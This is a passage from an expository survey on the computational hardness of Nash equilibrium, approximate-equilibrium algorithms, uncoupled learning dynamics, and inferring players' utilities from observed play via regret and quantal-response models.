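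The original exponential time hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, is false. OpenAI refuted it on 26 October 2026, and the next day Anthropic published a refutation with a computer-checked proof, in *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). But Deng, Li and colleagues explain in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) that the new algorithms reduce the exponent only by polylogarithmic factors, which the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD already allows. A much faster algorithm that solved 3-SAT formulas of length *n* in time 2^(*n*^0.9) would refute that hypothesis too, because End-of-the-Line translates into 3-SAT with little increase in size. The new algorithms have had no practical effect so far. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than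 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

### Guarantees in polynomial time

Rubinstein's theorem rules out polynomial-time algorithms only for sufficiently small errors. In 2006, Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou published a simple method that achieves an error of 1/2. It picks any action for the first player, finds the second player's best reply, and then finds the first player's best reply to that. The first player mixes their two actions evenly, and the second always plays the reply. Each player makes a best reply half the time and loses at most 1 the rest of the time, so neither can gain more than 1/2 on average by changing strategy.

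The method starts with the worker working. The inspector's best reply is not to inspect, and the worker's best reply to that is to shirk. The method therefore has the worker work half the time and the inspector never inspect. The worker could gain 2 by always shirking, and the inspector could gain 3 by inspecting. The worker's payoffs span a range of 10 and the inspector's a range of 15, so each could gain 0.2 of their range.

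Haralampos Tsaknakis and Paul Spirakis reduced the guaranteed error to 0.3393 in 2008. Their method repeatedly lowers the larger of the two players' possible gains from switching strategy until no small change helps, then adjusts the strategies once more. Reducing the error from there to 1/3 took about fifteen years. In October 2026, *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) reduced it to about 0.3095. OpenAI's Codex proposed the candidate algorithms and developed the proof, combining ways of mixing strategies that Li and Li had worked out earlier. *Breaking the One-Player Extension Barrier* (Tang, Ding and Fang, 2026) cites a further improvement to 0.30919. Nobody knows at what error between Rubinstein's small constant and 0.30919 polynomial time stops being enough.

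Symmetric games, in which both players have the same actions and swapping roles swaps their payoffs, allow a slightly better guarantee. Jaillet and Farina (2026), in *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games*, get an error arbitrarily close to 0.293 by solving a series of zero-sum games. Each solution gives either a good enough strategy or a way to repair the current one. Thirteen repairs are enough for an error of 0.3.

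With more players, the guarantees become much weaker. The classical method adds players one at a time and achieves an error of 1 − 1/*m* for *m* players, which is 2/3 for three players and 3/4 for four. Researchers have since found, with the help of a language model, an algorithm that achieves 1/2 for three players. Tang and colleagues improve the general formula to 1 − *σ*/*m* for any *σ* below about 1.587, once *m* is large enough. This error still approaches 1 as *m* grows, and an error of 1 guarantees nothing because no player can ever gain more than 1 by changing strategy.

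Deng and colleagues show that this is probably unavoidable. With help from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, they prove that, assuming the time hypothesis for PPAD, for any fixed error below 1 there is a number of players at which finding an approximate equilibrium takes quasi-polynomial time. They construct a game in which the average payoff is always close to zero, yet every player has a deviation worth almost 1 unless the strategies reveal an approximate equilibrium of a smaller, hard game. The result holds even if the approximate equilibrium condition only has to hold for some fixed fraction of the players, such as one in ten.

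In a graphical game, each player's payoff depends only on a few neighbours. If every player has two actions and chooses between them by tossing a fair coin, each gets the average of what the two actions would earn, so nobody can gain more than 1/2 by deviating. Argyrios Deligkas, John Fearnley, Alexandros Hollender and Themistoklis Melissourgos proved that guaranteeing any fixed error below 1/2 is PPAD-hard. So unless every PPAD problem can be solved in polynomial time, 1/2 is the smallest fixed error that a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee in all two-action graphical games.

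## Does the hardness of Nash equilibrium discredit it as a description of behaviour?

The PPAD results are about computers, but critics of Nash equilibrium draw a conclusion about people from them. Echenique (2013), in *Complexity*, collects several versions of the argument. The shortest, which the computer scientist Kamal Jain made about equilibrium prices in markets, is "If your laptop cannot find it, neither can the market". For games, the argument has four steps:

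1. No fast method finds a Nash equilibrium in every game.
2. Players cannot find, by thinking or by trial and error, what no fast method can find.
3. So players are not generally at a Nash equilibrium.
4. So an observer who infers utilities by assuming Nash equilibrium generally starts from a false premise.

Step 1 is a conjecture, but few computer scientists doubt it, even for approximate equilibria if the permitted error is small enough.

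Defenders of Nash equilibrium usually dispute step 2. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) reports their common reply that "the players will eventually get there" by adjusting to one another, without anyone computing anything. But a computer can simulate most such adjustment processes. If each round is easy to simulate and the players reach equilibrium after a reasonable number of rounds, the simulation is a fast method for finding equilibria. The reply therefore contradicts step 1, unless the players take so long that the observer's record would end before they reach equilibrium.

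The third step is the weakest because it moves from "not in every game" to "not generally". Hardness means that every fast method fails on some games, and those games have many actions or many players. It does not show how often people play such games, and the game between the worker and the inspector is not one of them. The third step establishes only that nobody can justify assuming equilibrium without looking at the particular game.

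Step 4 is about whether the observer's premise is true, and it is easy to confuse with the claim that inferring utilities is hard. Kuleshov and Schrijvers showed that a linear program quickly finds utilities that fit a given equilibrium. The observer's task is easy because the players are assumed to have found the equilibrium already. If they haven't, the program may return utilities just as quickly, but they will be wrong.

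### Players who know only their own payoffs

Some evidence against convergence to equilibrium does not depend on computing power. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a learning rule uncoupled if a player's adjustments depend on everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. This restriction is natural because other people's actions are much easier to observe than their payoffs. They prove that no smooth, deterministic, uncoupled rule guarantees convergence to Nash equilibrium in every game, even if we consider only games with a single equilibrium.

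One of their examples has three players with two actions each. Player 1 wants to do the opposite of player 2, player 2 the opposite of player 3, and player 3 the opposite of player 1. If every success is worth 1, all three choose each action half the time in equilibrium. Suppose an uncoupled rule always converged. The contradiction then goes as follows:

1. Raise one of player 3's payoffs from 1 to about 1.04. As in the inspection game, this changes someone else's equilibrium strategy. Player 1 now chooses one action 51% of the time, and the other two players stay at 50%.
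2. The rule must leave everyone at rest in this new equilibrium, so player 1 does not move from 51%.
3. Player 1 cannot see player 3's payoffs. In the original game, player 1 must therefore also stay at 51% whenever the others are at 50%.
4. The same holds for the other two players, so in the original game nobody corrects their own small drift away from 50%.

If the equilibrium attracted every nearby starting point, a small cloud of such points would have to shrink. The rate at which its volume shrinks is the sum of the three players' corrections of their own drift, which is zero. Some starting points must therefore move away. (The proof sets aside borderline cases in which convergence is slower than exponential.)

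Hart and Mas-Colell list several exceptions. Uncoupled rules do converge in two-player zero-sum games, where a player's own payoffs reveal the opponent's. Other uncoupled rules lead to correlated equilibria in all games. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, not entirely seriously, a "Coordination Conservation Law", under which either the equilibrium concept or the process that leads to it must involve coordination.

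They also point out that converging to an equilibrium is more demanding than being in one. If each player knows the others' strategies and responds as well as possible, they are in equilibrium, however they got there. An observer whose record shows steady frequencies and independent choices can therefore treat the play as a Nash equilibrium by assuming only that no player could gain by switching to a fixed action. This is easier to believe than that the players solved the game.

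Players who experiment at random can do better than the theorem suggests. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell show that uncoupled players can reach a pure equilibrium with certainty, if one exists, by remembering only the last two periods. But they find it by searching, which can take a very long time. If twenty players each choose at random between two actions, they play the game's only pure equilibrium about once in a million rounds.

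### How much the players must learn from each other

To measure how long uncoupled players need to find an approximate equilibrium, suppose Alice knows only her own payoff table and Bob only his. Each has *N* actions and unlimited computing power, and they want to exchange as few bits as possible. One way to exchange bits is through repeated play. In each round, each player learns only which action the other chose, which takes log₂ *N* bits, so *T* rounds convey about 2*T* log₂ *N* bits. If the players need many bits, they therefore need many rounds. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm made this connection in 2004.

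Sergiu Hart and Yishay Mansour used communication complexity to show that uncoupled players may need exponentially many rounds, in the number of players, to reach an exact equilibrium. *On the Communication Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013) explains that the result did not obviously extend to approximate equilibria because the proof for mixed equilibria uses a game whose equilibrium probabilities take exponentially many digits to write down. In *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016), Babichenko and Rubinstein proved that approximate equilibria are also hard to reach. For a small enough constant error, the number of bits the players must exchange grows at least as a power of *N* when there are two players with *N* actions each, and exponentially with the number of players when there are many.

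Göös and Rubinstein (2018), in *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, showed that two players with *N* actions each must exchange nearly *N*² bits to find an approximate Nash equilibrium, almost as many as it takes to send a whole payoff table. Ignoring constants, that is close to a million bits when each player has 1,000 actions, although about 100 bits are enough to write the equilibrium down. Finding an approximate correlated equilibrium in a game of that size takes at most about 10,000 bits.

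These bounds do not depend on any conjecture, so they would hold even if every PPAD problem were easy. But they describe the worst case, and for two players they are fairly mild. Two players with ten actions each could tell each other their whole payoff tables in a few hundred rounds. Players who already know each other's payoffs have nothing to communicate, and players who accept an error of 0.382 need to exchange very few bits. The bounds count most against equilibrium as a description of large groups whose members know little about one another.

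### A game whose equilibria form a loop

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, consider every rule that adjusts players' strategies continuously and without randomness, based only on the players' current strategies and everyone's payoffs. They prove that for one game with three actions per player, no such rule has exactly the Nash equilibria as its long-run behaviour.

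The equilibria of this game form a closed loop in the four-dimensional space of strategies. Because the loop has a hole and the space does not, it is impossible to carry every starting point smoothly onto the loop, just as a disc cannot be shrunk onto its rim without tearing.

Such games are rare, because almost any small change in the payoffs breaks the loop into separate equilibria. Milionis and colleagues therefore prove a version for approximate equilibria, with errors of up to about 9% of the payoff range. A random game has a positive chance of being one that this version covers.

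This result is weaker than it may seem. Biggar and colleagues describe a trivial rule in which the players pick one equilibrium and move straight towards it. This rule reaches an equilibrium from every starting point, even in the game with the loop. The theorem excludes it only because the theorem requires convergence to treat all the equilibria on the loop alike. However, the players can follow the rule only if they have already found an equilibrium.

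Biggar and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is computational after all. They conjecture that if some rule always converges to equilibrium and each of its steps is easy to compute, then every PPAD problem is easy. The conjecture places no limit on the number of steps, so it goes beyond the known hardness results. They confirm it for the rule above, and show that a more elaborate rule would make NP-complete problems easy for computers that can use randomness. The general conjecture is open, and they give reasons to think the usual methods of proof cannot settle it.

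### Explanations that ask little of the players

Many economists would reply that the model only requires people to behave as if they were solving the problem. If some easy problem would produce the same behaviour, no record of that behaviour can show that they solved a hard one.

For shoppers, Federico Echenique, Daniel Golovin and Adam Wierman proved exactly this in *A revealed preference approach to computational complexity in economics* (2011). When goods come in whole units, finding the best affordable bundle can be NP-hard. But if any utility function explains a finite list of purchases, then so does one that is easy to maximise. Echenique outlines the construction:

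1. Rank the bundles in the record in a way that agrees with every revealed preference.
2. Given new prices and a budget, find the highest-ranked bundle that the shopper can afford.
3. Spend whatever is left on the goods in a fixed order, buying as much as possible of the first good, then of the second, and so on.

Suppose three apples and one pear is the highest-ranked bundle in the record. If apples now cost 2, pears cost 3 and the budget is 12, that bundle costs 9, and the imagined shopper uses some of the remaining 3 to buy a fourth apple. Echenique and his co-authors prove that someone who always shops this way is maximising a utility function. The computation needed to choose this way grows only with the number of goods and the length of the record.

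But the fourth apple comes from the fixed order of goods, not from anything the shopper did. Zadimoghaddam and Roth object that such an explanation cannot predict the purchases of a shopper whose true utility is hard to maximise, because if it could, it would be an easy way of maximising that utility. The theorem therefore answers the charge that consumer theory requires too much of shoppers, but only when the theory is used to rationalise past purchases.

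It also does not carry over to every kind of choice. *Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2021) considers people who choose among risky combinations of many things, and requires their choices to be easy to compute for every menu they might face. A finite record of choices cannot show that this requirement is met. Suppose an investor maximises expected utility and cares only about total income from many assets. Unless P = NP, the investor's choices are easy to compute only if the investor is neutral towards risk.

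Someone with a harder objective may do better by using a rule of thumb. Camara shows that, for many objectives, easily computed choices cannot both obey expected utility theory and guarantee a fixed share of the best possible payoff. Rules of thumb that violate the theory can guarantee such a share, for example one half. An observer may therefore mistake a sensible response to a hard problem for irrationality. Someone whose choices look rational may also be maximising something other than what they want.

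Barman, Bhaskar and colleagues, in *On the Existence of Low-Rank Explanations for Mixed Strategy Behavior*, ask the same question about two-player games. Given several observed pairs of mixed strategies, they look for a single game in which every pair is an equilibrium and every unused action is strictly worse than the ones in use. They also want the game to be easy to solve, which they measure by the rank of a payoff table. The rank is the number of independent patterns needed to build all the table's columns. If either player's table has rank *k*, a known algorithm can find the observed equilibria in time *n*^*O*(*k*), where *n* is the number of actions.

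They prove that if any game explains the record, so does one whose rank is at most the number of observations. If one player never uses more than *s* actions at a time, a rank of 2*s* + 1 is enough, however many actions there are. The second result assumes that the observed strategies are not specially related to one another.

The proof of the second result shows what kind of explanation this is. Number the player's actions from 1 to *n*, and suppose that in one observation the player used actions 3 and 7. Choose the payoffs so that, against the opponent's strategy in that observation, action *i* earns

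−(*i* − 3)²(*i* − 7)².

This is zero for actions 3 and 7 and negative for all the others, so the player is right to use those two. Every observation with two actions gives a degree-4 polynomial like this one. Each is a weighted sum of the five patterns 1, *i*, *i*², *i*³ and *i*⁴, so the rank is at most 5.

These payoffs depend on how the observer happened to number the actions, and they are clearly not what the player wants. Barman and colleagues say that they are not trying to infer utilities. Their construction for the first result, applied to the single record of the worker and the inspector, gives the worker a utility that doesn't depend on working or shirking. The explanation may also become more complicated with each new observation, as Afriat's utility function does, so there is little reason to expect good predictions from it.

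Barman and colleagues also describe a record that no low-rank game can explain. The two players mix evenly over their first two actions, then over their first three, and so on up to all *n*. They take this as a sign that some records can be explained only by games that are hard to solve. But the game they use to explain this record is the search for a café, with *n* cafés instead of three. Its equilibria are easy to list, since the friends only have to pick the same set of cafés and mix evenly over it. So a high-rank game can be easy to solve, and it remains open whether any record of equilibrium play can be explained only by a hard game.

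### Evidence from sport and the laboratory

None of these theorems shows how people play. Some of the best field evidence comes from professional tennis. A server aims left or right while the receiver tries to anticipate the direction, and a server who mixes in equilibrium must win equally often with both. Walker and Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, tested this on ten matches between leading players, which gave forty combinations of server and side of the court. They could reject equal winning rates at the 5% level in only one of the forty, when chance alone would produce about two. However, the servers switched direction too often for their choices to be random.

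A test on so few serves has little power. With forty serves in each direction, for example, it would detect a difference between winning rates of 60% and 70% only about 15% of the time. In *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play*, Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) therefore examined nearly half a million serves from more than 3,000 matches. Winning rates were very close to the theory's predictions for men and somewhat less close for women, and higher-ranked players fitted the theory better.

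In football penalty kicks, the observer can also estimate the payoffs, because they are the chances of scoring. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals Play Minimax*, analysed 1,417 penalties. A kicker's natural side is the easier one to shoot to, which is the left for a right-footed player. The table gives the percentage of kicks that scored.

| | Goalkeeper chooses natural side | Goalkeeper chooses other side |
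|---|---|---|
| Kick to natural side | 69.9 | 92.9 |
| Kick to other side | 95.0 | 58.3 |

In the equilibrium of this game, kickers choose their natural side 61.5% of the time and goalkeepers 58.0%. The actual figures were 60.0% and 57.7%. These are averages over many players, but the agreement is still impressive.

Both sports are zero-sum contests with very few actions, played by people with years of practice. Linear programming solves such games easily, so this evidence supports Nash equilibrium only in games to which the argument from hardness does not apply.

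Laboratory subjects do less well in games that are just as easy. In *Nonmetric Test of the Minimax Theory of Two-Person Zerosum Games*, O'Neill (1987) had 25 pairs of people play a card game 105 times. In equilibrium each player chooses the joker 40% of the time, and on average the two sides chose it about 36% and 43% of the time. Brown and Rosenthal reanalysed the data in 1990 and found that many individuals were much further from equilibrium and that their choices depended on earlier rounds.

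Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, found a larger departure in a game that their subjects played only once. The payoffs are in cents, with the row player's first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 320, 40 | 40, 80 |
| Bottom | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

In equilibrium, the row player's probabilities have to make the column player indifferent, so the row player chooses Top half the time, however large the 320 payoff is made. Goeree and Holt found that 48% of row players chose Top when this payoff was 80, but 96% did when it was 320. Column players seem to have anticipated this, since 84% chose Right when the payoff was 320, close to the equilibrium figure of 87.5%.

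Hardness cannot explain this failure, because the equilibrium takes only two lines of algebra to find. An observer who assumed Nash equilibrium would still be misled. Suppose the observer knew every payoff except the column player's 80 for Top and Right. After seeing 96% of row players choose Top, the observer would infer that the missing payoff was about 42, because that value would make the column player indifferent.

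## Inferring utilities from players who learn or err

Assuming Nash equilibrium misled the observer of Goeree and Holt's game because the column players were not indifferent between their two actions. Researchers have tried two weaker assumptions. One is that players learn well enough to end up with little regret, which Zhang and colleagues also assume when they propose paying the players. The other is that players make mistakes, but make a mistake less often the more utility it loses them.

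### Bidders with little regret

A search engine runs an auction for advertising space each time someone searches, and advertisers keep adjusting their bids, often with software. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) worked out how to infer what a click is worth to such an advertiser. They assume that this value stays fixed, that the advertiser understands the rules, and that its average regret is low, but they assume nothing about how it learns or what it believes about its rivals.

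The search engine ranks ads by bid and quality, and an advertiser pays only for clicks, at the lowest bid that would have kept its position. Let *v* be the value of a click. If the advertiser had made the same bid *b*′ every time, its average number of clicks per auction would have changed by Δ*P*(*b*′) and its average payment by Δ*C*(*b*′). The search engine can calculate both changes from its records. Average regret is at most *ε* if

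*v* Δ*P*(*b*′) ≤ Δ*C*(*b*′) + *ε* for every fixed bid *b*′.

Suppose an advertiser takes part in ten auctions for a single position. The winner always gets one click, and the price is the highest rival bid, which is 2 in four auctions, 5 in four and 8 in two. The advertiser starts with low bids and later raises them. It wins all four auctions at 2, two of the four at 5 and neither of the two at 8, so on average it gets 0.6 clicks and pays 1.8 per auction.

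| Fixed bid | Clicks per auction | Payment per auction | What low regret implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 0 | 0 | *v* ≥ 3 − 1.67*ε* |
| Between 2 and 5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | *v* ≥ 5 − 5*ε* |
| Between 5 and 8 | 0.8 | 2.8 | *v* ≤ 5 + 5*ε* |
| Above 8 | 1 | 4.4 | *v* ≤ 6.5 + 2.5*ε* |

With no regret, a click must be worth exactly 5. With regret of up to 0.1, it can be worth from 4.5 to 5.5, and with regret of up to 0.2, from 4 to 6. Each constraint is linear in *v* and *ε* together, so the pairs (*v*, *ε*) that fit the record form a convex set, here a wedge with its tip at *v* = 5 and *ε* = 0.

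As with the worker's cost of effort, the weaker assumption widens the set of possible values but can keep the true one in it. Suppose a click is worth 6, and the advertiser needed several auctions to learn that it should bid above 5. It earned 1.8 per auction, while the best fixed bid would have earned 2, so its regret is 0.2. An observer who assumes zero regret will wrongly conclude that *v* = 5.

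Some records fit no value unless the observer allows enough regret. If the advertiser had won three auctions at 2, two at 5 and one at 8, no value would fit with regret below 0.6, and only *v* = 5 would fit at 0.6.

Dropping the equilibrium assumption hardly slows the estimate's convergence. If clicks and payments change with the bid at a bounded rate, the error in the estimated set shrinks with the number of sampled auctions *N* at the rate (log *N*/*N*)^(1/3). An earlier method by Susan Athey and Nekipelov, which assumes a static Nash equilibrium, achieves *N*^(−1/3). For a million auctions, the two rates differ by a factor of about 2.4.

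Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of data from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. They chose nine advertisers' accounts, all in one industry, whose bids changed often, sometimes several times an hour. For each listing (an ad and the search term it bids on), they picked the value that minimized regret as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned.

By this estimate, advertisers bid about 60% of what a click was worth to them. About 30% of an account's listings had almost no estimated regret, and the rest were spread fairly evenly up to a regret of 40%. Nekipelov and colleagues suggest that half of the listings had reached a stable state, more than the 30% with almost no regret in their data. Advertisers also seemed to bid a slightly smaller share of their value on listings with more regret, but the correlation was weak.

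The true values are unknown, so nobody can check the figure of 60%. Choosing the value with the least regret also makes every advertiser look as competent as the record allows. In the example above, this rule gives a value of 5 for the advertiser whose clicks were worth 6.

### A test against known values

Nisan and Noti (2018) could check the method in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* because they had assigned the players' values themselves. 120 people played in groups of five for 25 minutes, with one auction every second. They randomly assigned each player a value of 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins per click. The five ad positions attracted clicks between 2% and 38% of the time. Half of the players had to work out their own value from their earnings.

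Half of the sessions used the generalised second-price (GSP) rule, which is common in search advertising. The other half used the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, under which bidding one's true value is always at least as good as any other bid. The players never settled into equilibrium under either rule. They changed their bids more and more often as the session went on, even when they knew their value and the best strategy was to bid it.

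But their regret fell. In the second half of the session, players lost between 10% and 20% of what the best fixed bid would have earned, depending on the rule and on whether they knew their value. Nisan and Noti used these 750 auctions to estimate each player's value. For each whole number from 1 to 60, they calculated the regret the player would have had with that value, then chose the number with the least regret. The table compares the errors with those of methods that assume equilibrium, giving each root mean square error as a percentage of the true value.

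| Rule | Method | Error |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | Least regret | 23.4% |
| VCG | Average bid | 23.4% |
| GSP | Least regret | 25.5% |
| GSP | Best response to the distribution of rivals' bids | 28.9% |
| GSP | Equilibrium with the same prices as VCG | 30.6% |

The difference between least regret and a rival method is statistically significant only in the last row. Only 13% of the GSP auctions satisfied the rival method's equilibrium conditions, so Nisan and Noti had to adjust the other bids before they could apply it. Least regret's weaker assumption therefore did at least as well as equilibrium in this experiment. But an error of about a quarter is still large. If a click is worth 40 to a player, the estimate would be about 30 or 50.

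All the methods were least accurate for the players with the lowest values. Players with the highest value lost less than 6% of what they could have earned, while those with the lowest value lost more than half. A player with a low value should accept a poor position, but these players kept bidding for better ones. Under VCG, the estimation error was about 40% for the lowest value and 13% for the highest. Under GSP, the regret method overestimated the lowest value by 37% on average, putting it at about 29 coins instead of 21. Nisan and Noti assigned the values at random, so differences between the people cannot explain this pattern.

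Allowing more regret does not easily solve the problem. A player's true value stays in the set only if the observer allows at least as much regret as the player had. An allowance of 20% would be enough for the average player under every condition, but would exclude the true value of a player whose regret was 50%. Raising the allowance to 50% would keep that value but leave a very wide range for everyone else. Nisan and Noti got significantly more accurate estimates by taking a weighted average of all possible values, with more weight on those that implied less regret.

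An observer who only wants to predict the next choice can use the whole set of values consistent with past behaviour. *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (Alaei, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2019) considers an advertiser who repeatedly chooses among *k* options. The costs are public and change each round, but only the advertiser sees the rewards. The observer keeps every list of values under which the advertiser's total regret so far is within a known limit, then predicts the option that is best under the largest share of those lists.

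Wrong predictions narrow the set of possible values. Suppose an advertiser has two options, each worth between 0 and 1, and the first costs 0.2 more. The first is better for only 32% of the possible pairs of values, so the observer predicts the second. If the advertiser chooses the first anyway, and the observer allows no regret, only that 32% remains.

If the advertiser's total regret over *T* rounds is at most *f*(*T*), the predicted choices have a total regret of order at most

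*k*⁴ (*f*(*T*) + 1) log *T*.

Alaei and colleagues measure success by regret because no one can predict a choice between two identical options. Their guarantee is weak in practice. The bound on total regret grows like √*T*, and with ten options, ignoring constants, it falls below one unit of utility per round only after about 60 billion rounds. The method may do much better than this worst case.

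### What mistakes reveal

In Nash equilibrium, the worker who works 80% of the time likes working exactly as much as shirking. In a quantal response model, the same 80% is a sign that working is better for the worker and that shirking is an occasional mistake.

The usual version is the logit rule. If *U*(*a*) is the expected utility of action *a*, given how the others really play, the player chooses *a* with probability

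*x*(*a*) = exp(*λU*(*a*)) / Σ exp(*λU*(*b*)), summed over all actions *b*.

The number *λ* is the player's precision. When *λ* is zero, the player chooses at random, and as *λ* grows, the player comes closer to always choosing the best action. Yu, Salfity and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium*, explain the rule as the result of misperception. The player sees each action's payoff with an independent random error drawn from the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided, and chooses the action that looks best.

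Dividing one action's probability by another's and taking logarithms gives

log(*x*(*a*)/*x*(*b*)) = *λ* [*U*(*a*) − *U*(*b*)].

The frequencies now measure how much better one action is than another. For the worker, log(0.8/0.2) is about 1.39, so working is better by 1.39/*λ*. With inspections on 40% of days and a wage of 10, working is better than shirking by 4 − *g*, where *g* is the cost of effort. From the same record, Nash equilibrium implies that *g* = 4, while the logit rule with *λ* = 1 implies that *g* is about 2.61.

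A player with *m* actions has *m* − 1 independent log-ratios, which replace the *m* − 1 indifference conditions, so the observer has the same number of equations as before. In a three-by-three game, there are two equations per player either way, and they leave four dimensions of that player's utilities undetermined, not counting those hidden by strategic equivalence. But the right-hand sides are no longer all zero, unless the player uses every action equally often. With that exception, if the observer knows *λ*, a table of zeros no longer fits, and neither do the true utilities multiplied by ten.

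Much of the old ambiguity remains. The bonus-free worker with *g* = 2.61 prefers working by 7.39 when there is an inspection and shirking by 2.61 when there isn't. A worker who prefers shirking by about 4.6 when there is an inspection and working by about 5.4 when there isn't fits equally well. The logit rule also cannot distinguish rock-paper-scissors from the search for a café, because players who choose uniformly at random have log-ratios of zero in both games.

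### When the equations are enough

Zero-sum games are easier because both players' behaviour depends on the same payoffs. Liao and colleagues assume that each payoff is a weighted sum of known features with *d* unknown weights. They prove that the *m* + *n* − 2 equations described earlier for an *m* × *n* game identify the weights if and only if the equations have rank *d*, meaning that *d* of them are independent.

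Having more equations than unknowns does not guarantee that utilities can be identified. Suppose the observer knows that two people are playing rock-paper-scissors for an unknown stake. This gives four equations in one unknown. But both players choose uniformly whatever the stake, so each equation reduces to zero times the stake equals zero. The system has rank zero, so the stake could be anything.

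Liao and colleagues found both outcomes in simulations. In a four-by-six game with two unknown weights, the equations identified the weights, and the error shrank roughly like 1/√*N* as the sample grew from a thousand to a million plays. In a six-by-six game with six unknown weights, fewer than six of the ten equations were independent. The inferred payoffs did not converge to the true ones, although the predicted behaviour converged to the true behaviour. For such cases, they construct the set of all weights that nearly satisfy the equations. They also propose a way to choose one member of the set, the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights. This gives a stable answer, but the players' behaviour gives no reason to prefer small weights.

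In games with several steps, a player's choice also depends on what will happen later. The rewards at one step are therefore identified only if the rank condition holds at that step and every later one. In a simulated six-step game, increasing the sample from 10,000 to 100,000 reduced the error in the predicted strategies by about two-thirds but the error in the rewards by only about 40%.

All of these calculations are unreliable for rare actions because they take the logarithm of a small frequency. Whether a player takes an action once or twice in 1,000 rounds is mostly luck, but it changes the inferred utility difference by 0.69/*λ*.

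### Careless players and high stakes

So far we have assumed that the observer knows the precision *λ*. Doubling all the utilities and halving *λ* leaves every probability unchanged. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) point out in *Blind Inverse Game Theory* that an observer who doesn't know *λ* therefore cannot distinguish careful players in a low-stakes game from careless players in a high-stakes game.

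This problem does not affect ratios of utility differences. If a player chooses three actions 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, the log-ratios of successive frequencies are 0.69 and 1.10, so the utility gap between the second and third actions is about 1.6 times the gap between the first and second, whatever the precision.

To recover the scale as well, Virk and colleagues assume the observer knows the norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). They first estimate the weights multiplied by the precision, then rescale the result to the known norm. This determines both the weights and the precision if the rank condition holds and the players do not choose uniformly.

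They tested the method on simulated ten-by-ten games with five weights and 10,000 observations. Their "temperature" is 1/*λ*, and its true value was 2.

| What the observer assumes | Error in the weights |
|---|---|
| The correct length, with temperature unknown | 0.124 |
| Temperature 2 (correct) | 0.140 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.503 |
| Temperature 4 | 1.045 |

The large errors in the last two rows come almost entirely from scale. The true weight vector has length 1. If the assumed temperature is half the true one, every inferred weight is halved, which alone produces an error of 0.5. If the assumed temperature is double the true one, every inferred weight doubles, which produces an error of 1. The method that treats the temperature as unknown avoids these errors because it starts from the correct length. When Virk and colleagues gave it a length that was wrong by up to a factor of ten, its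 estimates of the weights' relative sizes were still accurate, but its estimate of the temperature was wrong by the same factor.

An observer will rarely know that length. Money can sometimes supply a scale instead, but the observer still needs to know *λ*. With a wage of 10, the worker's equation is 4 − *g* = 1.39/*λ*, so any cost of effort *g* below 4 fits some value of *λ*. Earlier experiments cited in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* put *λ* between 4 and 16 when utilities run from 0 to 1. On the worker's scale of 0 to 10, that range becomes 0.4 to 1.6, and the inferred cost of effort ranges from about 0.5 to 3.1.

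The observer also cannot safely use one player's precision for another. In Goeree and Holt's game, 96% of row players chose Top, which was better by about 11 cents on average given what the column players did. The logit rule then implies a precision of 0.28 for each cent of payoff. Column players chose Right 84% of the time, although it was better by about 37 cents, which implies a precision of only 0.045. An observer who used the row players' precision to infer the column players' missing payoff would get about 48 cents, which is only slightly closer to the true 80 than the Nash answer of 42.

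### Why some mistakes help the observer

Errors can reveal utilities that perfect play would hide. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* gives an example with a leader, who commits to a strategy first, and a follower. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Follower's action A | Follower's action B |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's action 1 | 100, 0.9 | 0.9, 1 |
| Leader's action 2 | −99, 0.9 | 1.1, 1 |

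Action A is dominated, since B gives the follower slightly more whatever the leader does. A perfectly rational follower never chooses A, so the leader can learn that A is worse but not by how much. A logit follower with a precision of 7.6, an estimate from experiments with people, chooses A about 32% of the time. The leader can infer the difference of 0.1 from that frequency.

The leader's best choice against a perfectly rational follower is action 2, which earns 1.1. But action 2 loses about 31 on average against the logit follower, while action 1 gains about 32.

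The paper proves that a leader with *m* actions can learn a logit follower's utilities, up to strategic equivalence, from the follower's exact response probabilities to *m* suitable strategies. A follower with *n* actions has *m*(*n* − 1) utility differences, and each response gives *n* − 1 equations, so the number of strategies needed does not grow with *n*. Learning from perfectly rational responses can require exponentially many observations in the worst case. Part of the advantage of learning from logit responses comes from the leader's freedom to choose the strategies, and the theorem also assumes that the leader knows *λ*.

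If the leader sees only individual choices, the number needed is of order

*m* log(*mn*/*δ*) / (*ρε*²),

where *δ* is the permitted chance of failure, *ρ* is the smallest positive probability with which the follower chooses any action, and the average error in the utilities is *ε*/*λ*. Since *ρ* is in the denominator, very rare mistakes are little use. Very frequent ones are not much better, because a follower who chooses almost at random hardly responds to utility.

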